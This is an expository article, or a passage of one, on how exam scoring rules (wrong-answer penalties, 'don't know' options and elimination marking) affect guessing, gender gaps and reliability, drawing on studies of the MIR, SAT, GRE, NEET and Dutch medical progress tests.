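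In Spain's medical residency examination, the MIR, the gap between men and women varied with candidates' scores. Medical graduates must take the exam to train as specialists in the public health system. A wrong answer deducts one third of the marks a right answer adds. Before 2015 each question had five options, so a blind guess lost 0.07 of a right answer's value on average. In 2015 the examiners cut the options to four, which brought the average to zero. According to the WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024), candidates answered nine more questions each in 2015 than in 2014. Among those in the top half by score, women left more blanks than men, but in the bottom fifth men left more.

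Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues conclude in the published version of that study, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (2026), that the change put men and women on an equal footing among candidates who answered most of the questions. The rise of nine answers is less informative, because different people took a different exam each year and the second exam may have been easier to attempt.

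### From blanks to scores

A large difference in the number of blanks may produce only a small difference in marks. Suppose women leave five more four-option questions blank than equally knowledgeable men, with L = 1/3. On average, they lose nothing if they would have been guessing blindly, 0.6 marks if they could have ruled out one option on each question, and 1.7 marks if they could have ruled out two. A study that counts only blanks therefore cannot show how much a penalty disadvantages anyone.

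In Baldiga's study, participants who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge. In the early version of Iriberri and Rey-Biel's study, giving credit for blanks increased women's disadvantage in the final score by 0.05 standard deviations and lowered them by about 10 places in the ranking. The effect on scores was much smaller than the effect on the gender gap in questions left blank. *The Gender-bias Effect of Test Scoring and Framing* (Espinosa and Gardeazabal, 2020) reports a field experiment in which women on average omitted more questions and got lower grades under the correction for guessing. The difference in scores was concentrated among the highest scorers, and gender differences depended strongly on how the rule was described.

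The largest test of removing a penalty for wrong answers comes from Chile, which dropped the penalty from its national university admission examination. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) compared results from before and after the change. Removing the penalty reduced a large gender gap in questions skipped. Gaps in performance also narrowed, but mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. The study compares different groups of candidates, so it lacks the control of a randomised experiment. Even so, another cause is unlikely, because the gap in skipped questions shrank just as the penalty was removed.

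*Hit or miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) found less cause for concern in Turkey's examination. The researchers had only candidates' scores, not their individual answers, so they used the pattern of scores to infer how often candidates skipped questions. In a section of 40 questions with a penalty of 1/4, anyone who answers every question must score 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on, because each error lowers the score by 1.25. A cluster of candidates at exactly those scores indicates that many left no blanks. The researchers fitted a model of answering to these patterns and estimated that candidates differed in their attitudes to risk, with women more cautious than men, but that these differences had little effect on scores. This result depends on the model being right about how candidates decide, whereas the Chilean study observed an actual change of rule. The two findings are compatible, since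 many of the questions left blank in Turkey may have been ones on which candidates could have made little more than a blind guess.

One randomised experiment found that negative marking did not harm women. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, gave more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university a final examination in which only one part penalised wrong answers, and randomly varied which questions carried the penalty. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected whether students answered but not their overall scores. Perrone and Funk explain that abler students did relatively better under negative marking, and that more of the abler students were women. Knowing more can therefore outweigh the disadvantage of guessing less, although that wouldn't help a cautious woman compete with an equally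 able man.

Removing the penalty for wrong answers may not eliminate a gender gap in examination scores, because the gap can also have other causes. Biancotti, Ilardi and Moscatelli investigated why men scored better than women in the Bank of Italy's recruitment test, where women left more questions blank. They experimented with the scoring formula and found no evidence that it discriminated against risk-averse candidates. Nearly 40% of the gap came from differences in who applied. Time limits may also matter. Ozer, Krishna and Akyol (2025) found in *Do Time-Constraints Matter?* that extra time benefited men more than women.

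### Who gets the places

When an exam selects only the highest scorers, a penalty can favour bold candidates even if guessing gains them nothing on average. Suppose two groups have the same spread of knowledge, with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The first group leaves 40 four-option questions blank, and the second guesses blindly at them with a penalty of L = 1/3. Both groups have the same average score, but luck widens the spread in the second group to about 10.6 marks. At a cut-off that 1% of the cautious group reaches, about 1.4% of the guessers get in. The guessers are also overrepresented among the lowest scores, but this doesn't affect who is admitted.

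Sunyer (2023) points to this effect in a review of the MIR, *La brecha de género en los exámenes de acceso*. Women made up 65% of candidates between 2018 and 2022 but only 54% of the top tenth by score. In 2022, women near the top scored up to 3 points below men with the same university record. That gap equalled 500 to 600 places in the ranking, about the distance between cardiology, the third specialty to fill, and ophthalmology, the sixth. Near the bottom, women scored about 2 points higher than comparable men.

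Blanks cannot explain most of the gap at the top, however, because the best candidates left hardly any. Sunyer instead suggests competition for places as an explanation, citing an analysis by Diez-Rituerto and colleagues of MIR results from 1983 to 2019. Compared with years when there were more than 60 places per 100 candidates, women's scores relative to men's were 0.04 standard deviations lower when there were 40 to 60 places, 0.09 lower with 20 to 40, and 0.14 lower with fewer than 20. In more competitive years women left more blanks but also made more mistakes. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020), who studied the 2019 examination, also thought that the women who would answer more questions without a penalty were probably not those with the best results.

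*Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* provides further evidence that pressure matters. It compares Chilean brothers and sisters from mixed-sex twin pairs on a school test with no personal consequences and on the university admission test two years later. The boys' lead in mathematics was larger on the admission test. In language, the girls led on the school test and the boys led on the admission test, although school grades showed no such shift. Comparing twins removes differences in family background, but the tests differed in more than their stakes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pressure from that of content or marking.

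Akyol, Key and Krishna judged the consequences for university places in Turkey to be small as well. In the MIR, by contrast, a few points can decide a doctor's specialty. Whether a small bias matters therefore depends partly on how many candidates score close to the cut-off, which an average effect on scores does not show.

### Is willingness to answer worth measuring?

A defender of penalties might say that the bias is partly desirable. Doctors and engineers often have to act on incomplete knowledge, so an examiner may reasonably prefer someone who will commit to a probable answer. Some evidence suggests that leaving questions blank reflects a lasting trait, since Karle and colleagues could predict blanks from lottery choices made months before.

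But an examination is a strange way to measure that trait. Under formula scoring with four options, the best policy is to answer whenever one's chance of being right is above 25%. Few patients would want a doctor to act on those odds when she could ask a colleague. The measure also varies with things unrelated to professional judgement. The Balearic students became bolder when the rule was reworded, and women in Turkey skipped more questions than men in mathematics but not in literature. Sunyer argues that selectors should measure attitudes to risk by a more valid and reliable method if they are relevant to the job, and otherwise keep them from affecting the score. This objection is hard to answer unless the examiner can show that bold candidates go on to do better work than cautious ones with the same knowledge.

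The ability to judge one's own uncertainty is distinct from boldness and is a better candidate for measurement. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2021), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, argue that women who hold back respond as any risk-averse person should, and that "do not know" answers to questions about finance do not show a fear of answering. In their experiments, people had money at stake and could spread their answers over several options according to how sure they were. Women then scored higher than men on tests of reasoning, as Petrova (2026) reported in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* when the work appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*. A test that forces candidates to choose between one answer and a blank would not measure this advantage.

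### Can instructions or practice remove the bias?

Budescu and Bar-Hillel doubted that examiners could prevent blanks just by explaining the scoring rule. They argued that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for people who misjudge their chances or who want something other than the highest expected score, and they recommended number-right scoring partly for that reason. Some people also object to guessing on principle. *Shut Up And Guess*, an essay on the reasoning forum *Less Wrong*, describes a student who refused to guess on true-false questions because he thought guessing was wrong. He later guessed freely on an eight-option test with no penalty, and said that this was different because there were more answers to choose from.

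There is better evidence for practice. MIR candidates prepare intensively, and Conde-Ruiz and colleagues found a much smaller gender gap in blanks among them than earlier studies had suggested. Yet preparation does not seem to eliminate the gap. About 22% of MIR candidates have taken the examination before, and Sunyer reports that among these repeaters women still leave more blanks than men and improve their scores by less. Repeaters have had at least a year to learn a simple scoring rule, so ignorance of the arithmetic is unlikely to explain these differences.

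## Why the SAT dropped its penalty, and which admission tests keep one

An examiner can remove the penalty if neither instructions nor practice stops candidates from leaving blanks they should fill. The College Board, the American non-profit that runs the SAT, did so in 2016. Under its old rule, a right answer earned one raw point, a blank earned nothing, and a wrong answer to a five-option question lost a quarter of a point. This was ordinary formula scoring, with a break-even probability of 20%.

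The College Board (2014) announced on 5 March 2014 that it would drop the deduction as part of a general redesign, and students first sat the new test in March 2016. The new test used number-right scoring, which the College Board calls "rights-only".

### Simplicity and market share

The College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) calls the old rule "complex scoring" and says that replacing it would make the test more straightforward to take, remove tactics unrelated to the knowledge being measured, and help students use their time efficiently. Students would also give their best answer to every question without fear of losing marks. *SAT Makeover Aims to Better Reflect Classroom Learning* (Adams, 2014) reports that David Coleman, the College Board's president, called the end of the penalty perhaps the most important change for students.

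The point about tactics is a claim about validity, and it fits the evidence that willingness to guess affects scores under a penalty. But the College Board did not say how much the old rule had distorted SAT scores. In the same passage it announced a cut from five answer options to four, and for that change it did cite its own research, which had found that the fifth option added little to the measurement and sometimes made questions worse.

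Critics saw a commercial motive in the redesign. The ACT, the rival admission test, had overtaken the SAT about two years before the announcement, and 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 took it, compared with 1.7 million for the SAT. The ACT did not penalise wrong answers and its essay was optional, and the new SAT copied both features. "These are all things the ACT has done for decades," a vice president of the test-preparation company Kaplan said in The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT*. In *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs* (Adams, 2014), Joseph Soares, a sociologist who studies admission tests, called the redesign a public-relations manoeuvre against the ACT and the roughly 850 colleges that by then let applicants choose whether to submit scores. Mark Schneider of the American Institutes for Research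 also described it there as a business decision.

A commercial motive may help explain the timing of the new rule, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one. The arguments for number-right scoring were decades old by 2014 and had already led to its use on the GRE in 1981.

### Who gains when wrong answers cost nothing

A mathematics teacher's blog, Math with Bad Drawings, argued against the change and then abandoned the argument. The blogger first objected to the popular name for the old rule, "guessing penalty", because the SAT deducted points for all wrong answers, whether they were guesses or reasoned mistakes. The deduction was also only large enough to neutralise blind guessing, not to punish it. According to the blog, the College Board never used the term, but its *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) later listed "No Penalty for Guessing" among the key features of the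 new test.

The blogger then imagined two equally able students who have each finished 10 questions of a 20-question section with a few seconds left. One starts work on question 11, and the other marks random answers to the rest. Under the old rule, the second student would gain nothing on average from guessing. With no penalty, she gains an average of 2 points if the questions have five options and 2.5 if they have four, which puts her 20% to 25% ahead of the first student. By this argument, the College Board had made the test more open to tactics, even though the change appeared to do the opposite.

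The blogger changed their mind after seeing that students typically answered 24 of every 25 questions. If nearly everyone answers nearly every question, the deduction hardly alters the ranking and mostly confuses people. One reader replied that the change still hurt the students who did leave blanks, even if there were few of them. The blogger conceded that much depends on how the blanks are distributed.

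The old SAT had 170 questions apart from the essay, so one blank in 25 comes to an average of about seven per student. If the College Board had changed only the scoring, a student with seven blanks would have missed out on 1.4 raw points, on average, by not guessing. If all the blanks had come from one student in ten, each of those students would have left 68 questions blank and missed out on an average of nearly 14 points.

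Some GRE candidates left questions blank even when the instructions told them to guess. Grandy (1987), in *Characteristics of Examinees Who Leave Questions Unanswered on the GRE General Test*, studied candidates from October 1984, three years after the test dropped its penalty. The tendency to leave blanks was most evident among several groups, including women, non-white and especially Black candidates, foreign citizens, older people, and those whose families had less formal education than average. It was also common among people who had taken the GRE under the old instructions. Many of those who left blanks did not fully understand when guessing is to their advantage, and many claimed to have read and heard instructions not to guess.

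These findings weaken the claim that number-right scoring removes tactics from a test. Candidates still benefit from never leaving a blank, but only if they know about this tactic and believe it works. It is far easier to teach than the old rule, and some of the confusion in 1984 came from advice that had recently been correct. Students who have only taken tests with number-right scoring should be less likely to leave blanks.

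Another reader of the blog suggested that the scoring machine should fill in a random answer wherever a student leaves a blank. That would be fair on average but would add luck to the scores. Giving every blank the average value of a blind guess would avoid the luck, but this is equivalent to formula scoring, with credit for blanks instead of a penalty for wrong answers.

### Why SAT scores before and after cannot settle the dispute

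Scores appeared to rise when the new test was introduced. Education Week (2017) reported that 93% of the class of 2017, or 1.7 million students, had taken it. It also reported that testing experts warned against reading the higher scores as better achievement, because the test and the score scale had both changed.

A change in the number of questions left blank could come from the scoring, the number of options, the content or the time limits, because all four changed at once. The number of options fell from five to four. A student who guessed blindly on every question could expect a raw score of zero on the old test and a quarter of the multiple-choice points on the new one. If the College Board had dropped the penalty but kept five options, she could have expected a fifth. The new test also had fewer obscure words and a narrower range of mathematics. By the College Board's figures, the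 time per reading question rose from about 63 seconds to 75, while the time per writing question fell from 73 seconds to 48.

Results for women illustrate the difficulty. The test-preparation company Compass Prep reported in *The Disadvantaging of Female Testers* that women's share of top scorers fell after the redesign, and complained that the College Board had not published its data on the shift. If removing a penalty helps women, as the Chilean reform suggests, something else must have caused the fall and outweighed the benefit. Chile provides better causal evidence because no redesign of this size came between the results being compared.

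Studies of the new SAT's validity have the same limitation. They compare its scores with students' later college grades, which tests the whole redesign, so even a clear improvement could not be credited to the scoring. The SAT experiment that Angoff and Schrader reported in 1981 varied only the instructions, so its results, although contested, are more informative about the penalty than the scores from 2016 and 2017.

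### The Advanced Placement exams and the GRE

The College Board had already dropped the penalty from its Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high school students take at the end of college-level courses. Until 2010 the multiple-choice score was the number of right answers minus a fraction of a point for each wrong one. Since May 2011 only right answers have counted, as the College Board (2010) stated in a revised scoring worksheet.

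The College Board gave mostly administrative reasons for the change to AP scoring. According to its announcement, which Diamond Bar High School in California reposted as *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, research had confirmed that both scoring methods were valid. But the College Board needed more versions of each exam as AP expanded around the world, and number-right scoring made it simpler to keep those versions comparable in difficulty. The College Board added that the exams would become no easier or harder, because it set the grade boundaries by how well college students did on the questions in trials.

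*Breaking news* (2010), a post on the AP physics teacher's blog Jacobs Physics, predicted that the change would make almost no difference on questions students had read, because they should always have been answering those. But random guesses at the end would now be critical for students who were running out of time.

The GRE Board removed the penalty from its Aptitude Test, later called the General Test, in October 1981. *A Summary of the Research Leading to the Revision of the Format* (Wild, Swinton and Wallmark, 1982) describes the board's discussions in 1980. The board recognised that formula scoring made scores slightly more precise, but it preferred number-right scoring because candidates would know exactly what the best strategy was. Its condition was that the change should not disrupt the meaning of reported scores, and early results from Angoff and Schrader's study suggested that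 any disruption would be small.

The board kept formula scoring for the Advanced Tests, now the Subject Tests, in fields such as physics and psychology. These tests cover so many topics that no candidate is likely to have studied them all, whereas anyone might know something about each question on the Aptitude Test. Discouraging random guesses therefore made more sense on the Advanced Tests. Frary later gave similar advice, to use the formula only where blind guessing would otherwise be common. The board also waited for practical reasons, because the technical questions were unsettled and some of the Advanced Tests might be discontinued.

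The GRE Subject Tests kept their quarter-point deduction for another 36 years. ETS dropped it in September 2017, as Shurts told Texan graduate schools in *Update from the TOEFL and GRE Programs at ETS* (2017). The stated benefit was that candidates could now approach both kinds of GRE test in the same way, answering every question even if they had to guess. That reason concerns convenience and doesn't address the old argument about unstudied topics. A physicist who never took a course in optics should now mark an answer to every optics question.

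### A penalty that still rewards guessing

India's NEET, the entrance examination for medical and dental degrees, keeps a penalty. *Information Bulletin NEET (UG)-2026* (2026), from the government's National Testing Agency, describes a paper of 180 questions with four options each. A right answer earns 4 marks, a wrong answer loses 1 and a blank earns nothing, for a maximum of 720. NDTV reported the same marking scheme for the re-examination held that year.

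In proportion to a right answer, this is the old SAT penalty, L = 1/4, and the break-even probability is again 20%. But with four options a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time, so on average it earns

4 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0.25 marks.

The agency would have to deduct 4/3 of a mark for each wrong answer to cancel this gain. Without a deduction, guessing would earn one mark per question on average. The current deduction reduces that reward, but never makes a blank the better choice for someone who wants the highest average score.

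A candidate who guesses on 20 questions she knows nothing about gains 5 marks on average, with about a 59% chance of gaining marks and a 23% chance of losing them. If she could narrow each question to two options, guessing would gain her 30 marks on average, so leaving them all blank would be a serious loss in a competitive examination. Candidates who take "negative marking" to mean that they should answer only when sure are misreading the rule.

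NEET's rules for faulty questions are another small reason to answer. If every option turns out to be correct, NTA gives 4 marks to all who attempted the question and nothing to those who left it blank. Everyone receives the marks only if NTA drops the question or finds no correct option.

Multiple-choice questions in the 2025 JEE Main, India's main engineering entrance test, had four options and the same marking scheme as NEET. GATE, the Indian examination for postgraduate engineering, deducted a third of a question's value for a wrong multiple-choice answer in 2025, which is exact formula scoring for four options. It deducted nothing on questions that required a numerical answer or could have more than one correct option. In the United States, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, mathematics contests for high school students, used five-option questions in 2024 and gave 6 points for a right answer, 1.5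 for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer.

| Test | Options | Right / wrong / blank | Break-even probability | Blind guess compared with a blank, as a share of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT before 2016 | 5 | 1 / −1/4 / 0 | 20% | 0 |
| SAT from 2016 | 4 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | +25% |
| NEET 2026, JEE Main 2025 | 4 | 4 / −1 / 0 | 20% | +6% |
| GATE 2025, one-mark questions | 4 | 1 / −1/3 / 0 | 25% | 0 |
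| AMC 10 and 12, 2024 | 5 | 6 / 0 / 1.5 | 25% | −5% |

The AMC never subtracts points, but it is the only test in the table on which a blind guess scores worse on average than a blank. A contestant who can rule out one option does equally well on average by guessing or leaving the question blank, and one who can rule out two does better by guessing.

The University of Waterloo's high school competitions in Canada limit this kind of credit. Under the rules that a reader of Math with Bad Drawings quoted in 2014, a right answer earned 5, 6 or 8 points, depending on the part of the paper, a wrong answer earned nothing, and each blank earned 2 points, up to a maximum of ten blanks. The break-even probability was therefore 40% in the first part, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. It fell to zero from the eleventh blank onwards, so a contestant with more than ten questions unanswered could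 only gain by guessing on the extra ones.

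## The "don't know" option and elimination marking in university examinations

The GRE Board kept a penalty on its subject tests because no candidate was likely to have studied every topic. Dutch medical schools had a stronger reason of the same kind, since beginners cannot know most of the answers on their progress test. The test gives students in all six years of the degree the same questions, set at the level expected of a new graduate.

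### The progress test and its question mark

Medical schools in Maastricht and Missouri developed progress tests independently in the 1970s. According to Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, Maastricht wanted to discourage students from studying only for the examination at the end of each unit. A test of the whole curriculum is very hard to cram for. Tio, Schutte and colleagues (2016) report in *The progress test of medicine* that about 10,000 students at five schools were by then sitting the Dutch version together four times a year, with 200 questions each time. Examiners graded each student against others at the same stage and combined the four results into one decision at the end of the year.

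Beside the usual options, each question offered a question mark, which meant "don't know" and earned nothing. Wrong answers carried the usual formula-scoring penalty.

The case for a "don't know" option is clearest for beginners. Ravesloot and colleagues cite a Canadian medical school whose first-year students answered only about 20% of a progress test. Suppose such a student knows 40 of 200 four-option questions and has to guess the other 160. She can expect to guess 40 correctly, as many as she knew, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Variation of that size can easily hide the difference between her and a classmate who knows 45.

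The question mark removes this noise without bias only if students use it where they would be guessing blindly, which is Lord's assumption.

### What students knew when they chose "don't know"

In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, Muijtjens, Mameren and colleagues (1999) tested whether students who answer "don't know" would beat chance if they had to choose an answer. Medical students at Maastricht took true-false tests at the end of two course modules, first answering "true", "false" or "don't know". They then had to change every "don't know" to "true" or "false". These replacements beat chance by 4.5 percentage points on one test and 5.9 on the other, so students were right about 55% of the time on questions they had declined to answer.

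Answering every question raised the average mark (right answers minus wrong ones) by 2.5 points on one test and 3.4 on the other, compared with a standard deviation between students of 11. These figures imply that students had chosen "don't know" for a little over a quarter of the questions. An equal loss for everyone would not change the ranking, but a student who used the option twice as often as average would have lost about twice as much.

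Reliability was higher with the "don't know" option. The advantage shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 on one test and from 0.08 to 0.05 on the other when the researchers counted only questions close to the core of the module. This would be expected if students had less need to guess blindly on material they had been taught.

Ravesloot and colleagues note that one group of researchers cited this study to argue against formula scoring in progress tests, while another cited it in favour because of the gain in reliability. Neither group could be sure that results from module tests would apply to progress tests.

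Ravesloot and colleagues therefore ran a trial, described earlier, on a progress test for trainee radiologists. After allowing for gender and length of training, scores on the unpenalised half explained 27% of the variation in penalised marks, and use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Among trainees with the same unpenalised score, each additional percentage point of "don't know" answers was associated with a penalised mark 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women. Women chose "don't know" slightly more often than equally knowledgeable men but lost fewer marks each time, and the two effects cancelled out.

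The 8% may overstate the effect of caution. On a true-false test, losing 0.39 points per omitted question implies the men would have answered about 70% of them correctly, far more than the 55% that Muijtjens and colleagues measured directly. Radiologists may have had more partial knowledge than undergraduates. But the unpenalised half had a reliability of only 0.62, so it was a rough measure of knowledge, and trainees who knew less also chose "don't know" more. Some of the 8% probably reflects differences in knowledge that the unpenalised half did not measure.

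Rutgers, van Raamt and colleagues (2017), in *Fourteen years of progress testing in radiology residency training*, report that the radiology test included a "don't know" option partly to imitate clinical practice, where a trainee can ask a supervisor. In October 2013 the examiners dropped both the option and the penalty for wrong answers because research had shown that they weakened validity.

The trial had suggested that, in nine of its ten comparisons, the number-right test would need between 33 and 230 extra questions, on top of about 100, to match the reliability of the penalised one. In practice reliability fell only modestly. By the figures Rutgers and colleagues give, it averaged about 0.90 in the regular tests from 2005 to April 2013 and 0.87 in the six that followed. Not all of that fall was due to the scoring, since the examiners also cut the test from 200 questions to 180. At the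 same time they introduced multiple-choice and other new question types, which reduce the effect of guessing and may have kept reliability up.

### A trial that found the opposite

In *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues gave 298 students from four Dutch medical schools two sets of 100 old progress-test questions. Each student answered one set with the question-mark option and penalty and the other under number-right scoring. They analysed the answers with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. This time number-right scoring was more reliable.

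| Trial | Test | Reliability with "don't know" and penalty | Reliability with number-right scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muijtjens and colleagues | Two true-false module tests | 0.72 and 0.74 | 0.66 and 0.66 |
| Ravesloot and colleagues | True-false progress test for radiologists | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues | Two sets of progress-test questions with two to five options | 0.73 and 0.77 | 0.80 and 0.82 |

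The penalised tests also produced 36 faulty questions, compared with 12 under number-right scoring. A question counted as faulty if, for example, the students who got it wrong were more able on average than those who got it right. Only two questions were faulty under both rules, so their wording cannot explain most of the difference. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the penalty caused the difference by making able students decide differently about whether to answer.

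I would not read the table as two results against one, though.

The third trial did not compare the marks students would have received. For the penalised tests, it ranked the possible responses to each question, from right answer to question mark to wrong answers, and estimated ability from the ranks. It also excluded the faulty questions before calculating reliability, which may have left the penalised tests shorter. It left out first-year students, for whom the question mark had mattered most.

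### Replacing the question mark with an adaptive test

The Dutch schools eventually switched to adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question to suit the student's answers so far, drawing on a bank of questions whose difficulty is known from earlier tests. Students in every year then get about half their questions wrong. Beginners no longer face 160 questions that are far too hard for them, so they have much less need of the question-mark option.

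In May 2022, 1,432 students at three schools sat both the old test and the adaptive one within a week of each other. Van Wijk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores, but only 0.51 among first-year students, possibly because beginners had answered so few questions on the old test. The adaptive test had 135 questions and took a median of 83 minutes, while the old one allowed four hours. Of the 422 students who left comments, 87 said they missed having the question mark, or "don't know", option. The schools then adopted the adaptive test nationally.

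The change allowed a much larger study. In their 2025 paper, van Wijk and colleagues linked the old and new results of 5,914 students at seven schools, each of whom had sat at least two old tests and three adaptive ones. They compared students in the same year who had equal scores on the old test but had used the question mark to different degrees. Those who had left more blanks did better on the adaptive test. A difference of one standard deviation in blanks went with the following difference in adaptive scores:

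| Year of study in 2021–22 | Difference in adaptive score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.22 |

Of two students with equal penalised scores, the one who left more blanks must have made fewer errors. Her better later performance suggests that the penalty had underrated cautious students, but perhaps she did better simply because she was less often wrong.

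An example helps to separate the two explanations. Two students sit 200 four-option questions and both score 60 after the penalty:

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right in total if 25% of blanks would succeed | Right in total if 35% would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder student | 80 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 101 |
| More cautious student | 70 | 30 | 100 | 95 | 105 |

The cautious student made half as many errors, but she also had ten fewer right answers. If both students would do no better than chance on the questions they left blank, they get the same score once they have to answer everything. She scores higher only if she has partial knowledge of the questions she left blank. If a fraction q of the blanks would have been right, then between students with equal penalised scores, each extra blank adds q − 1/k right answers when every question must be answered. Fewer errors alone would therefore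 not produce the result on a test of the same questions.

The adaptive test used different questions, and many students sat it months later. Students who make few errors may have a better sense of what they don't know and so may study more effectively in the meantime, which could account for part of the difference. But the comparison probably understates how much students knew about the questions they left blank, because students who know less generally leave more blanks and the old score was an imperfect measure of knowledge. On balance the inference looks sound, especially as Muijtjens and colleagues had asked students to answer the questions they had marked "don't know" and found that they did better than chance.

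The decline from 0.47 to 0.22 is harder to interpret. Older students may have learned to use the question mark better. But van Wijk and colleagues measured blanks in standard deviations within each stage of study, and one standard deviation may be a different number of questions in year 5 than in year 1.

Van Wijk and colleagues also used a statistical method to sort the students in each year into clusters with similar results. The link between leaving blanks and doing better on the adaptive test than the old score predicted varied a great deal between clusters. In year 1, two clusters of over 300 students each used the question mark more than average and got similar adaptive scores, but the link was strong in one and weak in the other. In year 4, a cluster of 518 students showed almost no link. In year 5, the link was mostly negative within clusters although it was positive for the year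 as a whole, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. One year-5 cluster of 236 students had left few blanks and scored above average on the old test, but fell slightly below average on the new one. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that these students had used the question mark strategically and that the old test had overstated their knowledge.

The clusters are weaker evidence than the results for whole years. Van Wijk and colleagues formed them partly from the adaptive scores they then tried to explain, and grouping students by an outcome can distort or even reverse its relationship with other measures. They acknowledge that some clusters overlapped and that their accounts of student behaviour are speculative, since they had no data on personality or attitudes to risk.

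### Is admitting ignorance a lesson in itself?

Tio and colleagues knew that the question mark could disadvantage students who were reluctant to guess, but they defended it, arguing that future doctors should learn to admit what they do not know.

If the "don't know" option teaches students to recognise their own ignorance, they should get better at it as they advance. But Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier study of progress-test results in which students in later years were more likely than first-year students to guess and get the answer wrong. That study had no comparison group without the option, so it cannot show that the option failed, but none of the trials described here shows that it succeeded.

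The "don't know" option is also a crude way to express doubt, because a student who has narrowed five options to two must either choose one of them or give the same response as a student who knows nothing about the subject.

### How elimination marking works

Elimination marking lets candidates show partial knowledge by striking out the options they know to be wrong. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and offers A, B12, C, D and K. A candidate who is sure only that it isn't D or K strikes out those two. She earns part of the mark because the right answer, C, is among the three options left. If she had struck out C, she would have lost marks.

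The traditional rule gives a quarter of a mark for each wrong option struck out and deducts a full mark for striking out the right one. Arnold and Arnold proposed a less generous rule, which Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried out in Belgium. A candidate who correctly strikes out x of n options earns

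x/((n − x)(n − 1)),

and one who strikes out the right answer loses 1/(n − 1), whatever else she does. With five options the two rules work out as follows:

| Options left | Traditional rule, right answer kept | Traditional rule, right answer struck out | Arnold and Arnold's rule, right answer kept | Arnold and Arnold's rule, right answer struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |
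| 2 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 3/8 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −3/4 | 1/6 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/16 | −1/4 |

Under the traditional rule, striking out an option that has probability p of being right changes the mark by (1 − p)/4 − p on average, which is positive only when p is below 20%. A candidate who has narrowed the answer to two options should therefore strike out neither of them, even if she thinks one is 60% likely to be right and the other 40%.

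Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, a candidate who correctly narrows a question to two options earns 3/8, the same as the average mark for guessing between them at even odds under formula scoring. If she favours one at 60–40, choosing it alone earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4/4, or 0.5 marks. So a candidate who wants the highest average mark never gains by leaving more than one option, and breaks even only when the remaining options are equally likely. The rule benefits a cautious candidate who is sure the answer is one of two options but would have left the question blank, because she can take a guaranteed 3/8 instead.

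### Elimination marking compared with negative marking

The traditional elimination rule raises marks. In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013), 176 life-science students at Swansea University answered the same 25 questions with and without elimination marking, with penalties in both formats. Average scores were higher with elimination marking, by 4.3 percentage points in one year group and 3.4 in the other, partly because the rule gives generous credit for narrowing the choice to two options. The students also said they felt more relaxed with elimination marking, but this was a voluntary practice test and many had not revised properly.

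Vanderoost and colleagues compared elimination marking with negative marking in real examinations taken by 683 medical students at KU Leuven. The students came from two year groups and took the same courses in paediatrics and gynaecology. One year group sat paediatrics with elimination marking and gynaecology with negative marking, and the other did the reverse. After adjusting for students' grades across the year, gender and examination date, the researchers found that the marking rule made no significant difference to average scores. Some students may still have gained and others lost, but the study could not show this because no student took the same examination under both rules.

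With elimination marking, the share of questions students left blank fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and the share they answered with a single option fell by 11.2 points. About two thirds of the answers that expressed doubt therefore seem to have replaced single answers, and one third seem to have replaced blanks. In gynaecology, women left more blanks than men under negative marking, and this gap shrank under elimination marking.

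The drop in single answers is the study's indirect evidence that elimination marking reduces guessing. Some students who stopped giving a single answer would otherwise have guessed between two options. Others may have been fairly sure of their answer but cautious enough to hedge when the new rule allowed it. Vanderoost and colleagues favour the first explanation but concede that they could not rule out the second.

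The evidence on anxiety is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only 27% of students returned the questionnaire. They rated their stress at 3.63 out of 5 for negative marking and 3.10 for elimination marking, but when asked directly whether negative marking was more stressful, they gave a neutral answer on average. The paper concludes that students preferred elimination marking, but their average preference did not differ significantly from neutral.

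Some students and teachers objected on medical grounds that a candidate could earn credit without striking out a dangerously wrong option. Such credit is always less than half a mark under Arnold and Arnold's rule, so nobody could pass on partial knowledge alone.

### Mental effort and student preferences

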